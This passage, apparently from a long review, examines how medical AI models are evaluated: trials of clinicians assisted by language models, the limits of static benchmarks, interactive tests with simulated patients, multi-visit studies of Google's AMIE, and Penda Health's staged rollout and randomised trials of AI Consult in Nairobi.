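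Newer models may already be better at asking for context, as OpenAI reports of GPT-5.5 Instant. That should reduce the first loss, but only a trial with users can show whether people make better decisions as a result.

### Doctors with a model

GPT-4 hardly helped doctors in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, even though doctors should be better than the public at telling a model what matters and at spotting a bad suggestion. Fifty doctors worked through six written cases, with or without the model. They scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

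Two trials from 2025 had better results. The table uses figures collected in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a *Nature Medicine* comment, and adds how much of the possible gain the doctors achieved:

*Share of gap closed = (doctors with model − doctors without) ÷ (model alone − doctors without)*

| Trial | Task | Doctors without model | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
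|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis, 302 difficult cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The second trial involved 92 physicians and used GPT-4 again. The third involved 20 physicians and a version of Google's PaLM 2 adapted for the task. In the third trial, an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top ten listed.

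A model's own score was a poor guide to how much it helped doctors. GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnosis and raised the doctors' score by 2 points, but it scored only 43.7% on management and raised theirs by 7. One possible reason is that a management plan is a list of steps, so a doctor can add the model's good ideas to it, whereas using a better diagnosis may mean giving up their own. The trials did not test this explanation, and with only five or six cases, one unusual case could change the result a lot.

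Medical students have gained much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Much of the effect came from one case of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels. Of the students with a model, 85.3% got it right, and none of the others did. If the trial used three cases, which would fit the percentages, this one accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference.

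The students, like the public in the Oxford trial, lacked knowledge that the model had. But they had medical training and a clinical case to work from, which may explain the different results. They may have left out less information when they described the case to the model, and they could probably judge its reply better than someone with no training.

There is limited evidence on doctors using newer models. The main 2026 study the comment lists, by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, compared OpenAI's o1 with physicians but did not test them working together. On management reasoning, o1 scored 89% and the physicians 34%. On 76 real emergency cases, o1 gave a second opinion at triage and got the diagnosis exactly or nearly right 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the physicians.

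On management, the possible gain is now 55 points instead of 8. Doctors' scores would rise by about 50 points if they closed 91% of that gap, as in the 2025 management trial, but by only 6 if they closed 11%, as in the 2024 trial. The model's score of 89% is the same in both cases, so a hospital can't use it to predict the gain.

### Can a benchmark justify using a model?

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks are useful for developing methods and finding promising models, but that deciding to use a model with patients requires other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow what happens after a system comes into use. They call for policy changes that reward developers for producing such evidence. One of them, Nigam Shah, is also the senior author of MedHELM.

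Their two reasons are that many models with top benchmark scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks and that some with modest scores have helped patients. The Oxford trial is an example of such a failure, although its participants were not real patients.

*Position* states in one version of its abstract that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", and in another that they "fundamentally cannot" establish it. The weaker claim is about how well current benchmarks have predicted results, so better benchmarks could make it false. The stronger claim rests on the fact that no static test can observe what people do with a model's answer. The evidence from users supports the stronger claim for any tool whose benefit depends on a person acting on its advice. It applies less clearly to work with little human involvement, such as assigning billing codes, where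 a test on a hospital's own records could come close to the real task.

A low score may still be enough to rule a model out, even if a high score can't justify using it. We don't need a trial to know that a model shouldn't advise on prescriptions if it doesn't know which drugs are dangerous together. The trials with users give this some support. In the Oxford trial and all three trials with doctors, people using a model did no better on average than the model alone. If that pattern holds, a model's own score on a task is roughly the highest average score to expect from users who know less than it does. A developer could have seen from Llama 3's score of 48.8% that the model was unlikely to make the public good at choosing a level of care.

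But a low score is a reason to reject a model only in the setup that was tested. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested models on current Australian clinical rules, such as who should get which vaccine. From memory, they scored between 51.5% and 92.7%. When the researchers supplied the relevant clause, every model scored at least 90% on the questions tested both ways. A clinic that rejected the weakest model for its 51.5% might be rejecting one that is usable in a product that looks up the rules, though the score would be a good reason not to use it without a lookup. The choice of model still mattered when the clause was supplied, because the worst model got 9.6% of answers wrong while the best made no errors.

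A modest score can also be good enough if the model catches what people miss. Suppose staff on a ward notice half of the patients who should get hospice care, and a model finds 60% of them. If the two miss patients independently, together they will find 80%:

*Share found by either = 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8*

A model that finds 75% could be less useful if it mostly finds the patients staff already notice. In the extreme case, where those 75% include everyone the staff found, the combined total would be only 75%. A benchmark that tests the model alone would rank the second model higher. (The ward would also need to know how many false alarms each produces.)

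A low score is a good reason to reject a model if the task requires the ability tested, the product won't supply what the model lacks, and the score isn't low because of something irrelevant, like the format of the answer. A score high enough to avoid rejection is still weak evidence that the model is safe. NOHARM tested 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Depending on the model, up to 22.2% of cases involved advice that could cause severe harm. Safety was only moderately correlated with scores on existing benchmarks of AI ability and medical knowledge, so a hospital could use those benchmarks to rule out some of the least safe models, but some unsafe ones would probably pass.

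Raman and colleagues propose testing in stages. A hospital would start with a benchmark, then collect some real questions from its users and compare them with the benchmark's. It would study users' decisions only for models that still looked promising. Raman and colleagues expect the objection that this would cost too much, and answer that the early stages need only a few samples.

The Oxford trial is a better answer to that objection. Payments to its 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, excluding the researchers' and doctors' time and the cost of running the models. That is a small sum for a company whose chatbot gives health advice to millions of people, and a developer could afford to run such a trial before each major release. Trials with people acting as patients can't replace prospective studies with real patients, but those cost far more, and Basu (2026) notes that evidence from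 live care remains scarce.

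## What do interactive tests add?

In an interactive test, a model has to gather the information that a vignette would have supplied, and this usually makes its diagnoses less accurate. The best recent models still name the right disease in most cases, but a model can reach the right diagnosis without asking all the questions or doing all the checks it should. A static test can't detect these omissions because it provides all the information at the start.

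### Turning a vignette into an encounter

In an invented vignette, a 61-year-old man has had severe chest pain since this morning. The pain came on suddenly and moved to his back. He stopped taking his blood pressure tablets two months ago. His upper blood pressure reading is 178 in the right arm and 142 in the left. His ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows no sign of a heart attack. The best answer is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

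To make this interactive, the designer tells the model only that a 61-year-old man has chest pain. Everything else goes into a case file, and the model has to ask for it.

| Finding | Who or what holds it | How the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The pain began suddenly and moved to his back | Simulated patient | Ask how it started and whether it has moved |
| He stopped his tablets | Simulated patient | Ask about medicines |
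| The pressures in his arms differ | Examination results | Ask for the pressure in both arms |
| The ECG shows no heart attack | Test results | Order an ECG |
| The aorta is torn | Test results | Order a CT scan of the chest with contrast dye |

Another language model usually plays the patient. It is given what the patient would know, but not the blood pressure or scan results. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, for example, the simulated patient has a summary of the history and must not add unsupported symptoms or findings. A separate program releases examination and test results. A strict program gives the blood pressure in both arms only if the model being tested requests both readings.

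The designer also has to decide what happens when the model orders a test that the real patient never had. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) first had their program reply that the result was not available. They found this reply hinted that the test-taker was on the wrong track, so they had a language model make up a plausible result instead.

The encounter ends when the model commits to a diagnosis or runs out of turns, often after 15 or 20. Suppose two models both diagnose the dissection:

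| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential questions asked | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Cost | $1,350 | $3,150 |
| Unsafe steps | None | Gave a clot-dissolving drug before the scan |
| Diagnosis | Correct | Correct |

Model A's bill covers a consultation ($300), an ECG ($50) and the chest scan ($1,000). Model B also ordered scans of the brain ($800) and spine ($1,000) that the man didn't need. The drug it chose treats some heart attacks but can kill someone with a torn aorta. Both models would get full marks on a static test that scored only the diagnosis.

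Several skills affect the result only in the interactive version:

- noticing what the patient hasn't mentioned and asking about it
- choosing examinations and tests, and doing the urgent ones first
- piecing together facts that come up at different points in a conversation
- changing course when a result doesn't fit
- recognising when there is enough evidence to stop

### The first drops in accuracy

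Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built an early large test from the hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. To reach a diagnosis, each model read the history of the illness and then requested examinations, blood tests and scans. Three models based on Llama 2 were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate this way than when they received all the information at once. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%.

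The models often reached a diagnosis before they had the evidence for it. The most accurate one ordered the enzyme tests for pancreatitis in only 56.5% of the patients who had it. But some of the drop may have had little to do with medicine, because the models tried to use tools that didn't exist once every two to five patients. Doctors beat the models by 16 to 25 points on a sample of 80 patients, but the doctors had all the information at the start, so we don't know how much accuracy they would have lost if they had needed to request it.

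The conversational test CRAFT-MD gives a better idea of why accuracy drops. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned 2,000 vignettes, most of them from MedQA, into conversations with a simulated patient. They then tested GPT-4 on four versions of each case:

| What GPT-4 worked from | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy without options |
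|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Summary of its conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Its conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With answer options, the conversation lowered GPT-4's score by 19.3 points. Summarising what the patient had revealed recovered only 4.2 of those points, so about 15 were probably lost because of facts that never came up. Without options, missing facts account for nearly the whole drop. This split is approximate because the summaries may also have left out facts.

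Removing the answer options from the full vignette lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, more than the conversation did. A static test with free-text answers would have revealed that weakness at much lower cost.

AgentClinic (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) uses separate language models to play the patient, report test results and judge the diagnosis. On 215 cases based on MedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1%, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 19%. A model's score on the ordinary MedQA test only weakly predicted its AgentClinic score. In a sample of conversations, GPT-4 obtained 67% of the relevant information on average (72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong). The small difference suggests that the amount of information was only part of the problem. When GPT-4 was wrong, it may have missed a fact that mattered more than several others, or drawn the wrong conclusion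 from the facts it had.

The models in these three studies are now old, but newer ones also lose accuracy. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 15 models and 468 cases, accuracy was 12.75% lower when models had to gather the evidence. The drop was associated with settling on a diagnosis too early and asking inefficient questions. *Hx2Dx* (2026), which used 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also found a substantial and consistent loss. Models that asked more targeted questions were right more often.

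Hager's group has since built a larger test. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 hospital cases covering 19 conditions, and the model has to name the exact test to run or body part to examine. The larger models scored 82% to 88%, far above the Llama 2 scores, despite having more conditions to tell apart. The comparison is loose because the cases differ. The researchers also kept only admissions with enough recorded evidence for a diagnosis, such as an ECG for a heart attack. This makes the scoring fair, but doctors sometimes have to decide without such evidence.

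When a test isn't on file, this benchmark's tools return a message that the lab cannot perform it. Nori and colleagues dropped that kind of message because it gave hints, so this benchmark's scores may be slightly too high.

### Scoring more than the diagnosis

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a benchmark that adds a price to each encounter. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A language model called the Gatekeeper has access to the case file, answers specific questions and refuses vague ones. Each consultation costs $300, and test prices come from a US health system's published list.

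| Who diagnosed | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one model play a panel of five doctors. One lists possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. The model o3 was about as accurate with this system as without it, at less than a third of the cost, so a score for accuracy alone would have shown almost none of the benefit.

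The physicians were generalists, and the journal publishes these cases because they are unusually instructive or hard, so the physicians' 20% score doesn't mean that o3 was four times as good as they were at ordinary diagnosis. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published results for newer ones.

*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generates new patients for every test, so models can't have memorised the cases. Software picks a disease from a database that links diseases to symptoms, and a language model writes a patient who has it. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 diagnosed between 48% and 73% of these patients correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. DeepSeek R1 stopped after about four turns and was right 63% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini took about eight and was right 72% of the time.

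AI judges also marked the conversations. No model scored above 3.8 out of 10 for taking a complete history, and even the top models got only 4 out of 10 for acknowledging uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B had the best mark for history-taking but the worst diagnostic accuracy. Either it asked good questions and drew the wrong conclusions from the answers, or the judges rewarded long lists of questions. The main results don't include marks for doctors, so it isn't clear what a good mark would be.

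Interactive tests can also grade how a model reaches its diagnosis. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), clinicians wrote 333 tasks and specified what the model must ask and do in each. A model passes only if it asks every required question, takes every required action and gets the diagnosis right. The benchmark also scores each part separately, so developers can see when a model got the diagnosis right but skipped a required question or action.

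The rule is strict, so a low pass rate wouldn't mean most encounters were dangerous. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time would pass only 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). A busy doctor might also skip a required question, sometimes for a good reason. Testing doctors under the same rule would help show whether models fail because they omit something serious or because the checklist is too long.

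### What counts as a good route?

*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores models partly on how closely they follow the course documented in a published case report. This gives a clear standard. But two doctors can investigate the same patient differently and both do it well, so a model can lose marks for taking a quicker or safer route than the original doctors did.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, propose a way round this in *PLOS Medicine*. Panels of clinicians would define an acceptable range of practice for each case, using guidelines, simulated encounters and records of real care. Testers would then score the whole course of decisions on three measures, which might apply to the man with chest pain like this:

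| Measure | What it covers | In the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Action appropriateness | Sensible steps at the right time | An early ECG, then a scan of the aorta |
| Process safety | No dangerous steps or missed checks | No clot-dissolving drug before the scan |
| Resource stewardship | No needless tests, referrals or costs | No scans of the brain or spine |

A panel might accept either a CT scan or an ultrasound taken from inside the gullet, since both can show a torn aorta. It might make a chest X-ray optional. Model A would do well on all three measures, and Model B would fail on safety despite making the right diagnosis.

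The proposal doesn't include a rule for combining the measures. If testers averaged them, a model that prescribed a dangerous drug could make up the lost points by saving money on scans, just as a reply to a patient can earn enough points for minor strengths to hide a serious omission. Reporting the measures separately and failing any encounter in which the model takes a dangerous step would be safer.

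Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn that developers may train models to raise the score without improving care. For example, a model could learn to ask every question that usually appears on the list, whatever the patient's problem. They expect these benchmarks to be technically difficult and expensive, since clinicians would have to agree on each case and update it as guidelines change.

### Consultations with actors

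Google used people as patients to test AMIE, its conversational system for diagnosis. According to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers ran a remote version of the OSCE, with feedback from both clinicians and the people playing patients. They assessed history-taking, diagnosis, management, communication and empathy. (Google has since tested AMIE over several visits.)

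Actors are especially useful for judging communication because they can report whether the consultation was confusing or cold. AgentClinic had simulated patients rate their confidence in the doctor, but Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are not a direct substitute for ratings from real people.

Tests that use people take much longer. Johri and colleagues estimate that software can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, with another 15 to 16 hours for experts to check a sample. People would need about 500 hours to play the patients and 650 to evaluate the conversations. A developer could use simulated patients to compare many versions of a model and save actors for the few that do best.

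### Working inside a record system

Some tests place the model in a simulated electronic health record, where it looks up information and enters orders as a clinician would. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) lists MedAgentBench (2025), an early example, alongside AgentClinic. These tests can catch mistakes that would not show up in a conversation, such as recommending the right drug but ordering it by the wrong route.

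Scores on *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer interactive test, are fairly low. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 31.7%. Planning treatment was the hardest type of task. Both models predate the current generation, so today's best may do better.

MIRA, a system that works through emergency cases in a simulated EHR, did much better on diagnosis. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) gave it real cases of eight diseases. MIRA interviewed a simulated patient, ordered tests, chose treatment and arranged admission. On 311 cases, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who used the same simulation. It also asked for a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the physicians.

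The safety results are encouraging but come from fewer patients. A physician reviewed MIRA's orders for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid prescriptions. But 3% of 468 prescriptions had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by injection. In a separate test with 80 cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lung, a modified version of MIRA admitted everyone who needed to stay in hospital. It also admitted about 30% of the patients with a clot who could have gone home.

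The format may favour the model, although Ferber and colleagues argue that the comparison with physicians is fair because everyone had the same patients and information. A doctor in an emergency department can see that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe, but has to work from text in the simulation. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, while the physicians requested 28.3%. Some of that gap may be because the physicians had to request tests through an unfamiliar interface.

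### How realistic are simulated patients?

Simulated patients tend to be unusually helpful. *VeriSim* (2026) criticises systems such as AgentClinic because their patients give accurate, coherent and complete histories as soon as the model asks. Real people forget, guess and leave out embarrassing details. In the Oxford trial, simulated users got much better results than real ones with the same chatbots.

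Designers of simulated patients face a trade-off between consistency and realism. When Ferber and colleagues reworded questions to MIRA's simulated patient, the answers stayed consistent 99.4% of the time. This consistency makes comparisons fair, because every test-taker meets nearly the same patient. It also makes the patient less realistic, since a real person might answer "no" to a question about medicines and then mention a daily aspirin when asked about blood thinners.

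The researchers tried six variations, including an anxious patient and one who spoke only French. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 10 points. They describe MIRA as stable because none of the drops remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But with only 80 cases per variation, the test could easily miss a drop of several points. The 10-point drop, which came from changing the patient's sex, should be tested again with more cases.

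Histories from hospital records can also reveal too much, because doctors write them after the visit has begun. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), 164 of 546 recorded histories contained information from later in the emergency visit. If a test includes the recorded history, as Hager and colleagues' does, the model may receive information it should have had to gather. MIRA's simulated patient had instructions to withhold such details, and a check of 933 conversations found no early disclosure of the diagnosis.

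Swapping the model that plays the patient may not change the rankings much. Tang and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the patient. The rankings correlated at about 0.95, and the top four models stayed in the same order. But all three patient models had the same case files and instructions, so they may have been too cooperative in the same way.

### Noisy scores

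Other details of the set-up can change a score greatly. GPT-4 scored 52% on AgentClinic with 20 turns, 25% with 10 and 43% with 30. It did badly with 10 partly because it sometimes ran out of turns without giving a diagnosis. The 25% may therefore reflect poor pacing rather than a lack of medical knowledge, but a reader who saw only the score couldn't tell.

A model can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks in an average run but only 28.0% in all three runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have completed only about 10% three times (0.463³). Some tasks must therefore be reliably within its ability, while on others it succeeds only some of the time:

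*Share of successes on unreliable tasks = (46.3 − 28.0) ÷ 46.3 ≈ 40%*

About four in ten of the model's successes were on tasks that it also failed at least once. This inconsistency matters to hospitals because the model would get only one attempt with each patient. Testers can measure it by repeating each case, but every repetition costs as much as the first run.

Interactive tests also tend to have fewer cases than static ones. With 300 cases and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so gaps of a few points between models may be due to chance. Tang and colleagues used five sets of 300 patients, but the top seven models still scored within about 5 points of one another, each with a standard error of 1 to 3 points. Schwethelm and colleagues used software to build a much larger test, with 10,000 cases, from records.

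Grading is easiest when the grader judges only the final diagnosis. On 112 diagnoses from Nori and colleagues' benchmark, the AI judge and physicians disagreed on five, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge was too strict. Grading a whole conversation is harder because the worst mistake may be a question the model never asked. A list of required questions helps because the grader can check each one separately, but someone has to write a list for every case.

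Three clinicians rated 20 AgentClinic conversations for realism, giving the simulated doctor an average of 6.2 out of 10 and the simulated patient 6.7. All three had helped build the benchmark. Outside clinicians, or patients with the simulated conditions, would be better judges.

### Do the scores predict results with real patients?

The studies of AgentClinic, CRAFT-MD, ClinDEF and MIRA used simulated patients, so they can't establish whether a higher-scoring model would do better with real ones. Ferber and colleagues call for prospective studies in real care to find out how safe MIRA is and how well its results carry over.

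The trial with Fitbit users provides some indirect evidence that these tests measure a useful ability. Chatbots that interviewed people diagnosed them more accurately than one that let the user lead, so asking questions matters for people with real symptoms. But the trial compared ways of running a conversation, not models with different scores on an interactive test.

Researchers can also check whether more experienced doctors score higher, as they should if the test measures clinical skill. In the MIRA study, the four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians scored 71.1%. The more experienced group did better, as expected, but the groups were so small that a few individuals could account for the difference. On AgentClinic, three physicians averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, which is too imprecise to tell us much.

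Researchers could check this directly by comparing simulated and real results for several models. Few hospitals will use enough models for that, so it may be more practical to study one model across many kinds of case. Researchers could test it on simulated patients with complaints such as chest pain, headaches and rashes, then see whether it makes the most mistakes on the same complaints in supervised use. The Oxford researchers made a similar comparison between simulated and real users across their ten scenarios, with mixed results.

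## What would following patients and systems over time add?

A doctor often finds out only weeks later whether a decision was right, when a test result arrives or the patient comes back worse. A longitudinal test follows the same patient, or the same deployed system, long enough to record such outcomes.

Researchers also use the word "longitudinal" for tests that ask about a long medical record. In one MedHELM benchmark, for example, a model reads a patient's coded history and predicts whether the patient will return to hospital. These tests are static even when the record covers many years.

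SCT-Bench comes slightly closer to following a patient, though each of its 750 questions still ends with a single answer. The model must judge how a new piece of information should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the choice of treatment, and its answers are scored against an expert panel's. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a model that scores near the maximum on multiple-choice exams may still do poorly on SCT-Bench.

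### One patient, three visits

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman has high blood pressure. The model being tested prescribes amlodipine, a common drug for the condition, and orders routine blood tests.

| When | New information | Sound response |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | Her blood pressure is 164/98, as it was on earlier occasions | Start treatment and order blood tests |
| Three days later | Her potassium is low, although she takes nothing that would lower it | Contact her, correct the potassium and order hormone tests |
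| Visit 2, week 4 | Her blood pressure is 150/92 and her ankles have swollen | Suspect the amlodipine and change the treatment |
| Visit 3, week 8 | The hormone tests show too much aldosterone | Revise the diagnosis and refer her to a specialist |

A patient seems at first to have ordinary high blood pressure, which has no single cause. Then a test result shows low potassium, a clue that her adrenal glands are making too much aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure. This condition needs different treatment, but the result arrives after she leaves, so a model that works only during visits could miss it.

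The swollen ankles test whether the model notices that a drug it chose earlier is causing harm, and reconsiders it. A common mistake is to treat the swelling as a new problem and prescribe a diuretic, which makes the body pass more water. Many diuretics would lower her potassium further.

A question writer could list everything known by week 8 and ask for the diagnosis. A good model would probably get it right, because the writer has already put the low potassium next to the hormone results. Three separate questions, one for each visit, would be harder, but the second would have to state which drug the patient was taking. A model that would have prescribed ramipril, which can cause a cough but seldom causes swollen ankles, would then be correcting someone else's prescription. In a full test, the model's decisions have to affect what happens to the patient.

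### AMIE over three visits

Google compared its conversational system, AMIE, with 21 primary care doctors in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 100 invented cases from five specialties, each spread over three visits. Actors played the patients by text chat. Each actor went through all three visits of a case twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which.

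AMIE carried a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan from one visit to the next. AMIE and the doctors could consult the same 627 clinical guidelines. Three specialists rated every plan without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written it.

| Visit | Whole plan appropriate: AMIE | Doctors | Treatments appropriate: AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 72% | 87% | 66% |
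| 2 | 96% | 80% | 90% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 81% | 94% | 71% |

The first visit alone would have led to the same conclusion about the plans as a whole. The later visits added more about the choice of tests, where AMIE was significantly better than the doctors only at visits 2 and 3.

These results are reported separately for each visit, but a patient needs an appropriate plan every time. The percentages imply that AMIE's plans were appropriate at all three visits for between 89 and 95 of the 100 patients, and the doctors' plans for between 33 and 72. The exact numbers, which depend on how often the inappropriate plans were for the same patients, would measure care over time better than three separate averages.

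A more basic limitation is that the case writers specified in advance how each patient's symptoms, test results and response to treatment would develop, according to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study. If AMIE had prescribed a harmful drug at the first visit, the patient might not have shown the harm at later visits. The study therefore tests whether a system can update a plan as new facts arrive, but hardly tests whether it notices its own mistakes.

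The study may also overstate AMIE's lead over the doctors. The doctors worked in Canada and India, but the specialists judged their plans partly against British guidelines. In the journal's *Peer Review File* for the study, one reviewer called a published case contrived and objected that a doctor had jumped to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions. On the other hand, visits meant to be weeks or months apart took place only a day or two apart, which probably helped the doctors remember their patients. Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

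Google's first study of AMIE with real patients, run with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, was much more cautious. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment while safety staff watched live. The patients' clinicians could then read what AMIE had found. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports that blinded raters judged AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and the safety of its plans to be similar to those of the primary care providers.

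The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It also covered one conversation before one appointment. Whether AMIE can manage a real patient's illness over several visits is still unknown.

### Trying a system silently, then in stages

In a silent trial, a model works on real patients' records as they come in, but the staff treating those patients don't see its output. Before anyone acts on the model's advice, the hospital can find out how often it raises an alert, how often the alert is right and how long the model takes. McKinney and colleagues describe silent use as a middle tier of evidence, above tests on past data and below randomised comparisons with routine care.

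Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used both silent running and a staged rollout for its tool, AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. As a clinician fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it for mistakes. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert pops up and stays until the clinician acknowledges it.

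Penda introduced the tool in stages:

1. In 2024, clinicians could ask an early version for feedback. Penda reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits.
2. In January 2025, Penda gave half of its clinicians a new version that ran automatically. For the other half, it ran silently.
3. During the first month, staff watched clinicians use it and fixed problems. Replies had become slow because so many clinicians were using the tool at once, which earlier testing had not revealed.
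4. From March, managers and colleagues coached clinicians to respond to the alerts, and the main study began.

Penda could compare clinicians who saw the tool's alerts with the half who did not. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them. After the fixes and coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The early problem lay in how quickly the advice arrived and what clinicians did with it, which a benchmark could not have revealed.

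Penda could also check the alerts against doctors' reviews of the records. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54% of those that ended with a yellow one and 34% of those that ended with a green one. The colour therefore helped predict treatment errors, but green did not rule them out. For the choice of diagnostic tests, reviewers found errors in about 30% of visits whichever colour the tool showed.

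### Did patients do better?

Two studies at Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. The tool was almost the same in both, but they measured different outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the second study, a registered trial.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
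|---|---|---|
| Period | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main outcome | Errors that doctors found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without (not significant) |
| What patients reported | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without (not significant) | Equal satisfaction |

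In the first study, 108 doctors reviewed 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These are large improvements, but the reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

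The reviewers saw only what the clinician had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record more, so some of the errors it removed may have been gaps in the notes. The largest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where reviewers can't tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or didn't record the answer.

In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted analysis suggested fewer failures with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients seen with the tool and 401 of the others, so a difference between clinics could easily distort the raw rates. The adjusted estimate, which accounts for the clinic and the clinician, is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

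Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits again preferred the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But the trial found no significant difference in whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it.

There are several possible reasons. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Clinicians in the first study had begun to trigger fewer red alerts even before seeing any advice. Clinicians also fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red-alert visits that experts reviewed during the trial.

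The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Experts rated 4.2% of the reviewed red-alert advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the study, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, gives a stronger reason to distrust reviews of notes. Health workers at two clinics examined patients, wrote a care plan for each and then revised it after advice from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia provided a further check.

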